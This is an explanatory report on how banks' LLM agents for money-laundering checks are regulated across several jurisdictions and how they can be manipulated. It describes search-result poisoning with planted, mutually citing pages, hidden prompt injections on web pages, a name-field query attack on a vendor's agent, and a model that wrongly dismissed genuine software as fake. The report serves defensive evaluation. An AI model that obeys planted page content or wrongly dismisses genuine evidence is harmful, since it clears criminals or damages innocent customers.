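AMLA's technical standards bind firms once the European Commission adopts them. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), finalised on 30 September, specify what information banks must collect and which sources count as reliable and independent. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) explains that the standards set common rules for checking identity by document, by officially recognised electronic credential or by another digital method.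 Electronic credentials leave an agent less exposed to manipulation, because ordinary software can verify them cryptographically, whereas a photograph of a passport needs interpretation.

On 2 December 2026 AMLA published its final guidelines on monitoring customers. Firms must make every effort to follow them, although the guidelines do not have the force of the Regulation. According to passages quoted in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026), firms should use company registers and public databases to detect changes in ownership, and a customer's statement alone is not sufficient where information needs verifying. An agent that updated Brackwater's list of owners from the director's email alone would not meet the guidelines, even if the email were true.

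The Regulation requires banks to check beneficial owners against central registers, and normally to report discrepancies within 14 days. The registers give an agent in the EU a second source that agents in the US often lack, though companies supply much of the registers' data.

AMLA published guidelines on business-wide risk assessments on the same day. Firms will have to show how their controls reduce risk, according to Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment*. A bank that lists an agent as a control will therefore have to show what the agent catches.

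The June 2026 draft of the monitoring guidelines was more specific about AI, and banks should check its points against the final text. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a law firm's summary, firms should:

- consider whether AI would improve their monitoring, without treating its presence as proof that the monitoring works
- close alerts automatically only when the automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk
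- be able to explain to the authorities what a tool does, how it works and what it produces
- follow a documented process of transition and validation when they materially change their monitoring methods

The condition for automatic closure is weak because it depends on the automated analysis, which a criminal would try to influence. If an agent reads a false invoice and finds nothing suspicious, the condition appears to be satisfied. A bank needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a fixed rule that blocks automatic closure whenever large sums leave within a day of arriving.

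According to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*, the draft also linked advanced tools to effective human oversight "where appropriate". This is looser than Article 76, which requires human intervention for the decisions it lists.

Payment firms wanted more clarity on what information they must get from suppliers. *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (Electronic Money Association, 2026) points out that the draft required "sufficient information" without defining it. The draft did not demand full technical interpretability, and the association asked AMLA to confirm that firms need no access to source code, model parameters or training data. That is reasonable for language models, because nobody can tell from the parameters how a model will treat a forged invoice. Test results on realistic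 cases are more useful, and a bank should insist on them. The association also asked AMLA to state that the duty to consider AI does not oblige firms to use it.

Agents that draft suspicious activity reports may soon have to use a common EU format. AMLA consulted on a draft in July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026).

### Whether the AI Act treats customer checks as high-risk

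The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These duties include human oversight, logging, risk management and accuracy requirements. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and ordinary KYC and anti-money-laundering checks are not among them.

The nearest entry covers AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The exception removes fraud detection only from the credit-scoring entry, although people sometimes describe it as a general exemption for financial crime tools. Money laundering is also not the same as fraud, since the money may come from bribes or drug sales. No entry covers an alert agent, so it is outside the high-risk category and does not need the exception.

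The agent's status can change if the bank reuses its output. Suppose the agent writes a risk summary about a self-employed customer, and the lending department feeds it into a system that decides on loans. The combined system evaluates creditworthiness, so the bank can no longer assume that the agent is outside the high-risk category. Brackwater's loan application would not raise this problem, because the creditworthiness entry covers people, not companies.

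Annex III leaves out biometric systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a tool that compares a director's face with a passport photograph. It includes emotion recognition, so a video interview tool that tries to infer whether an applicant is nervous could be high-risk.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but other parts of the Act already apply. People who deal directly with an AI system must generally be told so, which affects a chatbot that asks customers for documents. Since February 2025 the Act has also prohibited using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, this ban can cover private firms with a legal duty to assess such risks, including banks. A bank is much less likely to breach the ban if its agent flags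 Brackwater's director because of specific payments than because of the director's age and nationality.

### Testing and suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, so it applies to LLM agents even though it does not mention them.

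The strictest duties apply when a system supports a "critical or important function". That includes any function whose failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial services law. An agent that handles most of a bank's alerts would probably qualify, while one that formats reports for a few analysts might not.

Banks must have independent testers test systems that support these functions at least once a year. Authorities also require selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, with specialists imitating real attackers against live systems. DORA does not mention prompt injection, but a bank can include its agent in these tests. It has good reason to, because a conventional test might examine the servers and passwords without ever submitting a manipulated document.

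DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers. For critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank rights of access and audit, and the supplier must report developments that could materially affect its service. The bank must have an exit strategy and keep a register of its technology contracts. It must also consider the developer of the agent's language model as well as the company selling the agent.

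DORA's tests are about security and continuity. An agent can pass all of them and still clear a large share of suspicious cases.

### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023. The principles took effect a year later. They apply to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and designated investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They exclude most small banks, which lack that permission, and UK branches of foreign banks.

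Under SS1/23, a model is any quantitative way of turning input data into output that draws on theory from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. The definition expressly allows both the input and the output to be qualitative, a point the old American guidance left open. A language model is a statistical method for producing text, so an agent that reads invoices and writes a recommendation very probably meets the definition.

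The surrounding software is harder to classify, because it may consist of fixed rules about which tools the agent can call. The PRA asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of the principles to important rule-based methods too. A bank using an agent should apply them and validate the whole system, since a change to the instructions or tools can alter the results as much as a new model can.

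The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. A senior manager must be responsible for the framework. Internal audit should assess it, and banks should hold suppliers' models to the same standards as their own. The PRA can consider a bank's response to a supervisory statement when judging whether the bank controls its risks properly, although the statement is not a law.

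The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks' money-laundering controls. It relies on existing rules, and in September 2025 it confirmed that it did not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. The FCA's rules require banks to have comprehensive and proportionate systems against money laundering and to regularly assess whether those systems are adequate. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also require banks to assess and mitigate risks when they adopt new technology. These duties apply to the small banks and foreign branches that SS1/23 does not cover.

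The FCA's approach lets firms change tools without waiting for new rules, but it gives them little help in deciding how much testing an agent needs. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on senior managers' accountability for AI. Guidance on those subjects would not directly set a limit on how many suspicious cases an alert agent may miss.

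### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises banks and sets their anti-money-laundering duties in Notice 626, which is legally binding. Banks must assess the risks of new technology before using it, monitor customers and maintain an independent audit function. The notice has no rules specifically for LLM agents.

MAS proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft applies to all financial institutions, a much wider range of firms than SS1/23 covers, and includes generative AI and AI agents. MAS proposed a 12-month transition from the date it issues the final guidelines. A bank should check the points below against any final version.

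Under the draft, a bank would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Rating reliance is helpful for agents because it can differ between two banks that use the same product on the same kind of alert. A bank whose investigators only glance at the agent's recommendations relies on the agent more than a bank whose investigators check them carefully, so it should control the agent more strictly.

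The controls would cover a system's whole life, including data, testing, human oversight, suppliers, monitoring and changes. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for oversight. Breaching MAS guidelines does not in itself carry a penalty, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk.

### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has pushed banks towards AI more directly than the other supervisors have. In a September 2024 circular, it asked banks to study whether they could use AI to monitor for suspicious activity and to prepare an implementation plan based on the results. Banks had to submit both by the end of March 2025. The HKMA saw AI as a way to find suspicious patterns that fixed rules miss and to reduce false alarms.

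The request for a feasibility study does not require a bank to adopt AI, nor does it approve any particular agent. The circular covers monitoring systems broadly, so a bank could respond with a statistical model and leave investigations to its analysts.

Banks have to look to the HKMA's 2019 high-level principles on AI for the controls. These hold the board and senior management accountable and call for thorough validation before use, regular review, sufficient explainability and records that auditors can follow. They predate LLM agents but apply to AI in general.

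Another circular, from August 2024, covers generative AI that deals with customers and recommends keeping a human in the loop early in deployment. It would apply to a chatbot that asks Brackwater for its invoices, but not to the agent that later reads them for an investigator. This division is awkward for dealing with manipulation, because the same hostile invoice reaches both.

### How the regimes compare

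A bank can't rely on rules on AI alone when deciding what needs human approval. All four jurisdictions require senior management to approve a relationship with a foreign politically exposed person, whatever technology prepared the file. If the bank classifies the wife who owns 30% of Brackwater as such a person, an agent cannot accept the company on its own in any of them.

In the table, "required" means binding law or rules impose the duty. "Recommended" includes supervisors' expectations and draft guidance, and "silent" means the text has no specific provision on the point.

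| Regime | Legal force | Generative agents | Validation | Monitoring of the tool | Human decision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Binding from 10 July 2027 | Covered as AI systems | Silent on models; risk assessment before launch required | Required for controls in general | Required for accepting, refusing or dropping customers and changing the extent of checks | Required |
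| AMLA monitoring guidelines, June 2026 draft | Guidance | Covered as AI tools | Recommended after material changes | Recommended | Recommended where appropriate | Required by the Regulation |
| EU AI Act, for ordinary customer checks | Binding, in stages | Covered, but not high-risk | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| DORA | Binding since January 2025 | Covered as information technology | Security testing required; silent on accuracy | Required for security and continuity | Silent | Required for technology risk |
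| UK: SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for firms with internal-model permission | Very probably covered by the definition of a model | Recommended | Recommended | Silent on individual cases | Recommended |
| UK: money-laundering law and FCA rules | Binding | Silent | Silent on models | Required for controls in general | Required for politically exposed persons; otherwise silent on AI | Required where the firm's size and nature justify it |
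| Singapore: Notice 626 | Binding | Silent | Silent on models; risk assessment before use required | Silent | Required for politically exposed persons; otherwise silent on AI | Required |
| Singapore: AI guidelines, 2025 draft | Guidance | Covered by name | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended in proportion to risk | Recommended |
| Hong Kong: money-laundering law and HKMA statements on AI | Law binding; AI statements are guidance | Covered by general AI principles; separate guidance for customer-facing tools | Recommended | Recommended | Required for politically exposed persons; recommended at first for customer-facing generative AI | Recommended |

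## Screening news about a customer, and how results can be manipulated

A customer with a genuine passport, a correct share register and no entry on any sanctions list can still be the subject of a credible bribery report. Banks run adverse media searches to find such reports, but the customer, a rival or a paid publisher may have influenced the results before the agent reads them.

### A screening system step by step

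Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have published a complete design for a screening agent. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, describe open-source software that searches the web for a person and gives a risk score between 0 and 1, which they call the Adverse Media Index. It works in five steps:

1. **Search.** The software sends the person's name to Google, with a date of birth or known affiliations if the user has them. In the tests it took the first ten results. It can leave out social media profiles, directory sites and file types it can't read.
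2. **Page retrieval.** It downloads each page and keeps the main text without the menus and advertisements. If it can't read a page, it logs the failure and leaves the page out of the score.
3. **Splitting and indexing.** It cuts the text into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find the ones closest to a question.
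4. **Scoring.** For each page, the language model answers three questions using the most relevant passages. It rates how confident it is that the page describes a person with this name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's reported activity is. Each answer is a score from 0 to 1 with a written reason. The software then averages each question's scores across the pages.
5. **Verdict.** The model receives the questions, the separate page scores and the reasons. It then rates how risky it would be to do business with the person and explains its rating.

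The model has an advantage over a keyword search because it reads words in context. Chernakov and colleagues give the example of "arrested", which has different meanings in a report on fraud and a report on a project's arrested development.

In this design, the steps run in a fixed order and the model does not request further searches, even when it finds a passing mention of a court case that an analyst would look up.

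The identity question asks only whether the page describes a person with the customer's name, so a page about a different person with the same name could correctly receive a score of 1. A bank should ask whether the page describes its own customer, and give the model the customer's birth date, employer and home town to compare with the page.

### Mean scores and the miss rate

Chernakov and colleagues tested three models on four groups of people. The table gives the mean final score for each group.

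| Group | Source of the names | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Computer scientists who publish often | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | OpenSanctions, a public database | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulatory watchlists | People subject to warnings, fines, bans or similar action | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned | The US sanctions list | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

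All three models put the groups in the expected order, with a wide gap between the clean and sanctioned groups. But a mean does not show how many people the system would wrongly clear. Under GPT-4.1-Mini, the sanctioned group's mean was 0.730. If the bank investigated anyone who scored 0.5 or more, and all 100 people in a group scored 0.73, it would miss nobody. If 73 scored 1 and 27 scored 0, the mean would be the same but the miss rate would be 27%. The researchers plot the spread of scores, but they do not choose a cutoff or report a miss rate.

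Even the highest-scoring model gave the watchlist names a mean score of only 0.179. Scores can't be negative, so at most 36% of those names could have scored 0.5 or higher, and at least 64% scored below 0.5. Not all of these would be misses, since some people are on watchlists for minor breaches. But a bank that chose a cutoff of 0.5 because it separates scientists from sanctioned people would clear most of the people on the watchlists. A cutoff of 0.1 would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

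The two extreme groups are also easier to screen than a bank's real customers. Pages about sanctioned people often mention the sanctions, and the bank's list screening should catch these people anyway. Searches for well-known scientists mostly return their own work, so few results are likely to be about a criminal with the same name. A news search is most valuable for people who are on no list but have credible reports about them, and none of the four groups consists of such people.

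Chernakov and colleagues do not report testing the system against someone who plants, hides or alters pages to change the score, so their results describe how it performs when nobody interferes.

### Combining many pages into one result

Suppose a search for Brackwater's director returns ten pages. One is a credible report of bribery, which the model scores 0.9 for risk. The other nine are trade-fair notices and company profiles, which it scores 0.05 each. The mean score is (0.9 + 9 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.135.

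If the bank searches more thoroughly and reads ten more harmless pages, the mean falls to 0.0925, even though the bank has found nothing that rebuts the bribery report. If the director were obscure and the search found only the report and one harmless page, the mean would be 0.475. Averaging therefore favours people with a lot of coverage, including those who can pay for it.

In the Luxembourg design, the verdict step also receives the separate scores, so the model can give the 0.9 more weight. But the model is supposed to factor in how consistent the evidence is across pages, and one damaging report among nine harmless pages is inconsistent evidence. Chernakov and colleagues do not measure how often the verdict step discounts a lone damaging report.

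Under a safer rule, the software discards a page only if it is clearly about someone else or comes from a source with no credibility, and then uses the highest remaining risk score. The table compares this rule with taking the mean and with taking the highest score without discarding any pages.

| What the search returned | Mean | Highest score | Worst credible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true report (0.9) and nine harmless pages | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
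| The same report and nineteen harmless pages | 0.0925 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A report about a namesake (0.9) and nine harmless pages | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.05 if the identity check works |
| A false accusation (0.9) and nine harmless pages | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.05 if the bank recognises the source as worthless |
| Ten harmless pages, with the true report missing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To apply the rule, the software has to keep each page's identity score together with its risk score. Separate averages of the two scores do not show whether the page with the alarming story was about the right person.

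Keeping the worst finding also produces more false alarms. If the model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless pages, and these errors are independent, about 10% of innocent customers with ten pages will have at least one false finding, as will about 18% of those with twenty. The extra false alarms are usually acceptable if an investigator can dismiss each one by reading one article. No rule for combining scores helps when the report never reached the agent, as in the last row of the table.

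### Failures without any attacker

Even without interference, reports can fail to reach the agent or reach it attached to the wrong person. Namesakes are the most familiar problem. The old story about customs fraud at a firm with nearly the same name as Brackwater could lead an agent to accuse the wrong company. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true report because the name is spelled differently.

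Names from other alphabets are especially prone to this, because people transliterate them in several ways. A High Court judgment of July 2026 gives the claimant's name as Mktrchyan in its title, while the article in dispute spells it Mkrtchyan. An agent that compared names letter by letter might not match the two spellings. The Luxembourg test largely avoided the problem by using politically exposed persons whose names were available in the Latin alphabet.

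The Luxembourg system also reads only English sources. One of Brackwater's owners is the sister of a foreign deputy minister, and the first reports of any corruption would probably appear in that country's press. A bank should search in the languages of the countries where a customer lives and does business, and test the agent separately in each, because an agent that works well in English may not work well in another language.

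The system also gives old and new reports equal weight, although a twenty-year-old tax dispute may have little bearing on a customer today. An arrest report can be accurate but misleading if the authorities later dropped the case. The agent should therefore record the date of each event and look for its outcome, instead of ignoring all reports over a certain age.

Finally, some pages are missing from the search engine's index, rank too low to reach the first ten results, or are behind a paywall. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) could get only a short preview for about 30% of the ordinary results they stored, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. Investigative newspapers often charge for access, so the pages an agent can't read may include some of the most useful ones.

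### Favourable pages that crowd out true reports

A customer can push a damaging report out of the first ten search results by publishing flattering interviews, award notices and company profiles, all of which may be accurate. Even if the report stays in the results, the extra pages make the results less negative on average and make the report look like an exception.

Chen and colleagues measured a closely related form of manipulation. They asked 13 models 44 questions that called for recommending a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a chosen brand, and checked whether the agent recommended it.

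| Type of manipulation | Average success across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in one page | 0.3% |
| False facts hidden in one page | 2.4% |
| A search preview that does not match its page | 1.2% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

Across all types of manipulation, the success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, apparent agreement between sources worked 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. An agent that treats agreement as confirmation therefore needs a way to tell whether the sources are independent.

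A prompt that warned the model about unreliable sources helped only partly, reducing the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. *SafeSearch* (2025), an earlier study with 300 test cases, also found that search agents were highly vulnerable to unreliable results and that reminder prompts were of limited use.

Asking a model whether its own answer is reliable is also unsafe. In the Chen study, models rated the credibility of their successfully manipulated answers to consumer technology questions at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer gave them an average of 0.30.

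Models can also be too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but in a side test with no attack, it denied in 8 of 10 cases that genuine software was real or safe to use. A model with that tendency might dismiss a true report of bribery as planted.

These figures come from a product-recommendation task in which the researchers guaranteed that the planted pages would appear in the results, so they are not miss rates for screening news about people. Screening could be easier to defeat, because a launderer only needs the agent to find nothing, not to believe or recommend anything. Results differ so much between models that a bank should run a similar test on the model it plans to use.

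Search engines' filters remove older kinds of search spam, but text written to influence the language model still works, according to research cited in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026). The paper proposes a defence that moves suspect pages down the results, limits the influence of any that remain, and tries to preserve honest evidence. In news screening, the bank should also keep the suspect pages on file, because planted pages praising a customer are a reason to look more closely at that customer.

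### Removing true reports from search results

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* documents a 2025 case in which true reports disappeared from Google. One of the foundation's articles, about efforts to suppress reporting on a technology executive's arrest, stopped appearing even in a search for its exact headline. Bing and DuckDuckGo still showed it at the top.

Someone had repeatedly misused a Google tool for reporting outdated pages, and a flaw in the tool let it remove live pages too. Between 7 May and 23 June, Google received nine requests against the foundation's article and 21 against two articles by the journalist Jack Poulson. Google doesn't record who submits these requests, so the foundation could not find out who was responsible. Google then fixed the flaw, and in August it rejected new requests of the same kind.

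Poulson told 404 Media that the discovery was a complete coincidence (*Journalist Discovers Google Vulnerability That Allowed People to Disappear Specific Pages*). Search Engine Journal wrote that another publisher reported losing a dozen articles through the same tool. If publishers barely noticed that their own articles were missing, an agent that had never seen them would have had no reason to suspect that anything had been removed.

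In the executive's case, prosecutors never brought charges and a court had sealed the arrest record. A bank might reasonably give such a report little weight, but it has to see the report to decide that.

People can also have results removed lawfully. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* explains how to ask Google to leave a page out of searches for a person's name. The page stays online, so a search for the person's company or the event may still find it.

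### False accusations

Manipulation can also make an innocent customer look guilty. In October 2024, a website called The London Post accused the businessman Ovik Mkrtchyan of being a key player in a corruption network in Uzbekistan. About five weeks later, Revolut began a compliance review of one of his companies. Revolut suspended the company's account in January 2025 and announced in March that it would close the account. Another provider refused to open an account for a second company.

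Mkrtchyan sued the website's owner for libel. In July 2026 the High Court judge awarded £105,000 and found that the article was "an effective cause" of the lost banking services, because it had come up in due diligence checks (Fordham, 2026, *Mktrchyan v 2Trom Media Group*). The defendants never appeared, so nobody challenged the evidence, and the judge made no findings about the banks or other third parties. The judgment doesn't mention AI, and the harm came from ordinary compliance checks, but an agent could repeat it faster and at more banks.

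5RB, the chambers of Mkrtchyan's barristers, says in its summary *Businessman awarded £105,000 and indemnity costs following corruption allegations* (2026) that the article was one of the few English-language reports about him. When someone has so little coverage, a single false story can dominate the results.

The evidence that Fordham accepted had several warning signs that an agent could have checked. The article named no journalist and included no comment from Mkrtchyan. It made vague, partly contradictory accusations on a site that mostly carried local London news. The site claimed to belong to a press regulator but was not on the regulator's membership list. The site still appeared on Google News and had about 50,000 visits a month, so popularity and a place in a news index are poor evidence of reliability.

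The judge did not establish who was behind the article, but such coverage can be bought. For *Information wars*, Dinneen (2026) interviewed the anonymous operator of a website that appeared to belong to a disinformation network. The operator admitted gladly taking money from oligarchs and gambling businesses to publish stories. A company could pay such a site for stories that damage a competitor's access to banking.

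The wording of the Luxembourg questions offers little protection against false articles. Two of the questions include an instruction to consider only what the page explicitly states, which discourages the model from inventing details. But a false article states its accusations explicitly, so the model would score them the same way as true ones.

### Text aimed at the agent

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injections and found them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two further data sources brought the number of confirmed instances to about 15,400. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments and metadata, so an analyst who opened the page would not see them.

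Of these instances, 1,521 tried to manipulate reputations, mostly by promoting products or demanding citations and favourable reviews. The closest parallel to a bank's customer checks is a group of 48 that promoted job candidates to automated hiring systems, because the people under review were trying to influence the software that reviewed them.

The researchers also tested whether 13 models would follow such instructions while summarising a page. Smaller models did so up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the text kept the page's structure. A screening system that reduces every page to plain text, as the Luxembourg design does, may therefore lose some protection unless it also removes the hidden parts.

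Hidden instructions were also the least successful type of manipulation in the study by Chen and colleagues. On Gemini 3 Flash, they worked in 2.3% of cases, while false facts hidden in the same places worked in 18.2%. A filter that looks only for commands would miss those false facts, as well as the fake institutions and fake agreement that worked far more often.

### When a name field changes the search

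A customer can also affect the search without publishing anything. Unit21, which sells software for investigating financial crime, hired the security firm Doyensec to test its product, including its AI agents. Perelman (2026) describes the findings on behalf of Unit21 in *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI*.

The product built its web searches from the fields in a customer's record without cleaning the text. Search engines treat certain characters as commands, so a small edit to the name field could change the meaning of the query. Doyensec created a record for a well-known person and made such an edit. The damaging results disappeared and the agent returned a profile of an unrelated person, so its report would have recorded that the search found nothing damaging.

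Unit21 now removes characters with a special meaning before it sends a query. That should stop this attack, but real names can contain punctuation, so the wrong rule could spoil searches for honest customers. The bank should record the exact query next to the original name so that a reviewer can compare them.

According to Perelman, Doyensec tested extensively for prompt injection and found a theoretical path in the design, but none that an attacker could exploit from end to end. Perelman credits this result to Unit21's strict limits on what its agents can do. This is the vendor's own account of a single product, but the search flaw is a useful warning to other banks and suppliers. The search could fail without the model obeying a hidden instruction, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the failure.

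### Countermeasures

The first protection is to use more than one search source. In the 2025 removal case, a second search engine would have found the missing article. The agent should also search for different spellings of the name, the customer's companies and any known events, in each relevant language. If one source returns a serious report that another leaves out, the agent should send the report to an investigator and point out the discrepancy. Searching several sources won't help if the publisher has deleted the article, because every search engine will eventually drop it.

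Licensed news archives cover part of that gap. They hold the text of articles that publishers have agreed to supply, often including paywalled ones, and manipulating Google's results does not change their contents. But archives can omit the small local outlets that report a scandal first, and publishers can withdraw articles from them, so the bank also needs web searches. Some suppliers sell ready-made risk profiles based on news and official lists. Chernakov and colleagues note that outsiders can see little of how these services calculate their scores, so a bank should obtain the underlying articles too.

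Source grading means recording how far the bank can trust each report. The outlet's name alone is not enough. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) describes sites that took down articles by prolific cryptocurrency writers. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Entrepreneur, Forbes and CIO had run articles under the names of writers whose existence Press Gazette, a trade magazine, could not verify. A bank should grade each article by its author, its evidence, whether the subject had a chance to respond, and whether court or company records support it.

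The grades should apply equally to favourable pages, or a customer could cancel out a well-documented report with paid interviews. Pages that repeat or cite the same original should count as one source. A low grade should not automatically remove a serious allegation, because small outlets sometimes publish true stories first. An investigator should look for confirmation before the bank acts against the customer.

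Finally, the bank should separate "not found" from "clean" in its records. A low score can mean that the agent read about the customer and found nothing wrong, or that it found nothing about the customer at all. Four possible results make the difference visible:

| Result | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding | At least one credible page links the customer to misconduct | An investigator reads the original page |
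| Clean | The agent read pages about the customer and found nothing adverse | The bank records the sources, queries and date |
| Not found | The agent found no page that was clearly about the customer | The agent tries other sources and spellings, and the bank relies more on other evidence |
| Incomplete | The agent could not read one or more relevant pages | A person opens those pages or finds another copy |

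A "not found" result is a reason to suspect the search when the customer is prominent, though it is normal for a private person. If the agent in Doyensec's test had checked whether the returned profile matched the customer, it would have recorded "not found" for a well-known person, and an investigator could have asked why.

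## Reading identity documents that may be forged or carry hidden instructions

A news search is only useful if the bank knows whose name to search for. When someone opens an account remotely, the bank usually gets that name from a photograph of a passport, which it compares with a short video of a face. The customer supplies both, so either may be fake, and the document may also contain text meant to change what the agent does.

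### From the upload to the customer's file

Brackwater's director photographs a passport in the bank's app, records a selfie video and uploads the company's certificate of incorporation. The table lists the steps that follow and the kind of tool that suits each one.

| Step | What happens | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | The app takes the pictures and checks that they are sharp and come from the phone's camera | Fixed software |
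| Text extraction | Software turns the image into text and sorts it into fields such as name and birth date | Optical character recognition (OCR) for passports; a language model can help with company records, whose layouts vary |
| Authenticity | Software tests the check digits and the chip and looks for signs of editing | Fixed software and specialised image detectors |
| Face checks | Software compares the selfie with the passport photograph and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera | Specialised biometric software |
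| Comparison with registers | The bank looks up the company, its number and its directors | Fixed software for exact matches; a language model to explain differences |
| Entry in the file | The bank saves each confirmed field and its source | Fixed software, which accepts the agent's proposals only in set formats |

Fixed software is better than an LLM wherever a rule gives one right answer. The machine-readable lines in a passport include check digits, which the issuer calculates from the other characters. Suppose the director was born on 18 March 1971, which the passport encodes as 710318. The software multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 84. The check digit should be the remainder after dividing by 10, which is 4. If the software had misread the first 1 as a 7, the sum would be 102 and the remainder 2, which wouldn't match the printed 4, so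 the software would read the line again.

This test catches any single misread digit in a date. A few lines of code do the calculation correctly every time, while a language model may occasionally make a mistake. But the formula is public, so a competent forger will also get the check digits right. A correct check digit is therefore evidence only that the software read the passport properly.

The chip in a modern passport is much stronger evidence. It holds the owner's details and photograph with a digital signature from the issuing country, and verification fails if anyone changes the data. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of identity-document forgery by Das, C and Ramachandra (2026), notes that the bank needs a device that can read the chip, that many remote processes can't use the chip, and that an attacker can sometimes relay a genuine chip's signals from elsewhere. A valid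 chip also doesn't establish that the person presenting the passport is its owner.

A language model is more useful when documents follow no template. Brackwater's certificate has no chip, and its foreign holding company may describe its ownership in several paragraphs written in another language. A model can translate them, identify the shareholders and explain why two spellings probably refer to the same firm. It can also flag contradictions across the file, such as a director whose date of birth would make them twelve when they signed the company's accounts.

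Models can also help before any customer's document arrives. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that write plausibility checks as code, which experts can inspect before anyone relies on it. Ordinary code then checks the documents without a model reading them, so instructions hidden in a document can't influence a model.

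### False content in a convincing document

Forging a passport takes less skill than it used to. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground service that sold AI-generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents.

FinCEN (2024) warned that criminals had opened accounts with identities they had probably produced with generative AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Banks often discovered the false documents only when they reviewed the account-opening file again. A bank should keep the original image for such reviews, because resizing and compression can alter traces of editing.

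In a 2025 test series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured how well commercial software detects forged identity documents. It gave seven systems genuine documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through its investigators' laboratory. Five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one met both standards. The worst system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fake as it was to accept a genuine document.

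DHS kept the systems anonymous, but two suppliers with strong results identified themselves. The percentages below come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The last two columns apply them to a bank that receives 10,000 documents, 100 of them fake.

| Supplier | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes that get through | Honest customers rejected |
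|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | About 1 | About 312 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | About 14 | About 59 |

Microblink's system is much safer, but about three-quarters of the documents it rejected would be genuine, so a bank that treated every rejection as proof of forgery would turn away hundreds of honest people.

A bank comparing suppliers should ask for both error rates and for the share of images that the system could not process. Otherwise, a supplier could make its error rates look better by leaving out the difficult images. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), a draft standard from an industry body, defines these as three separate measures.

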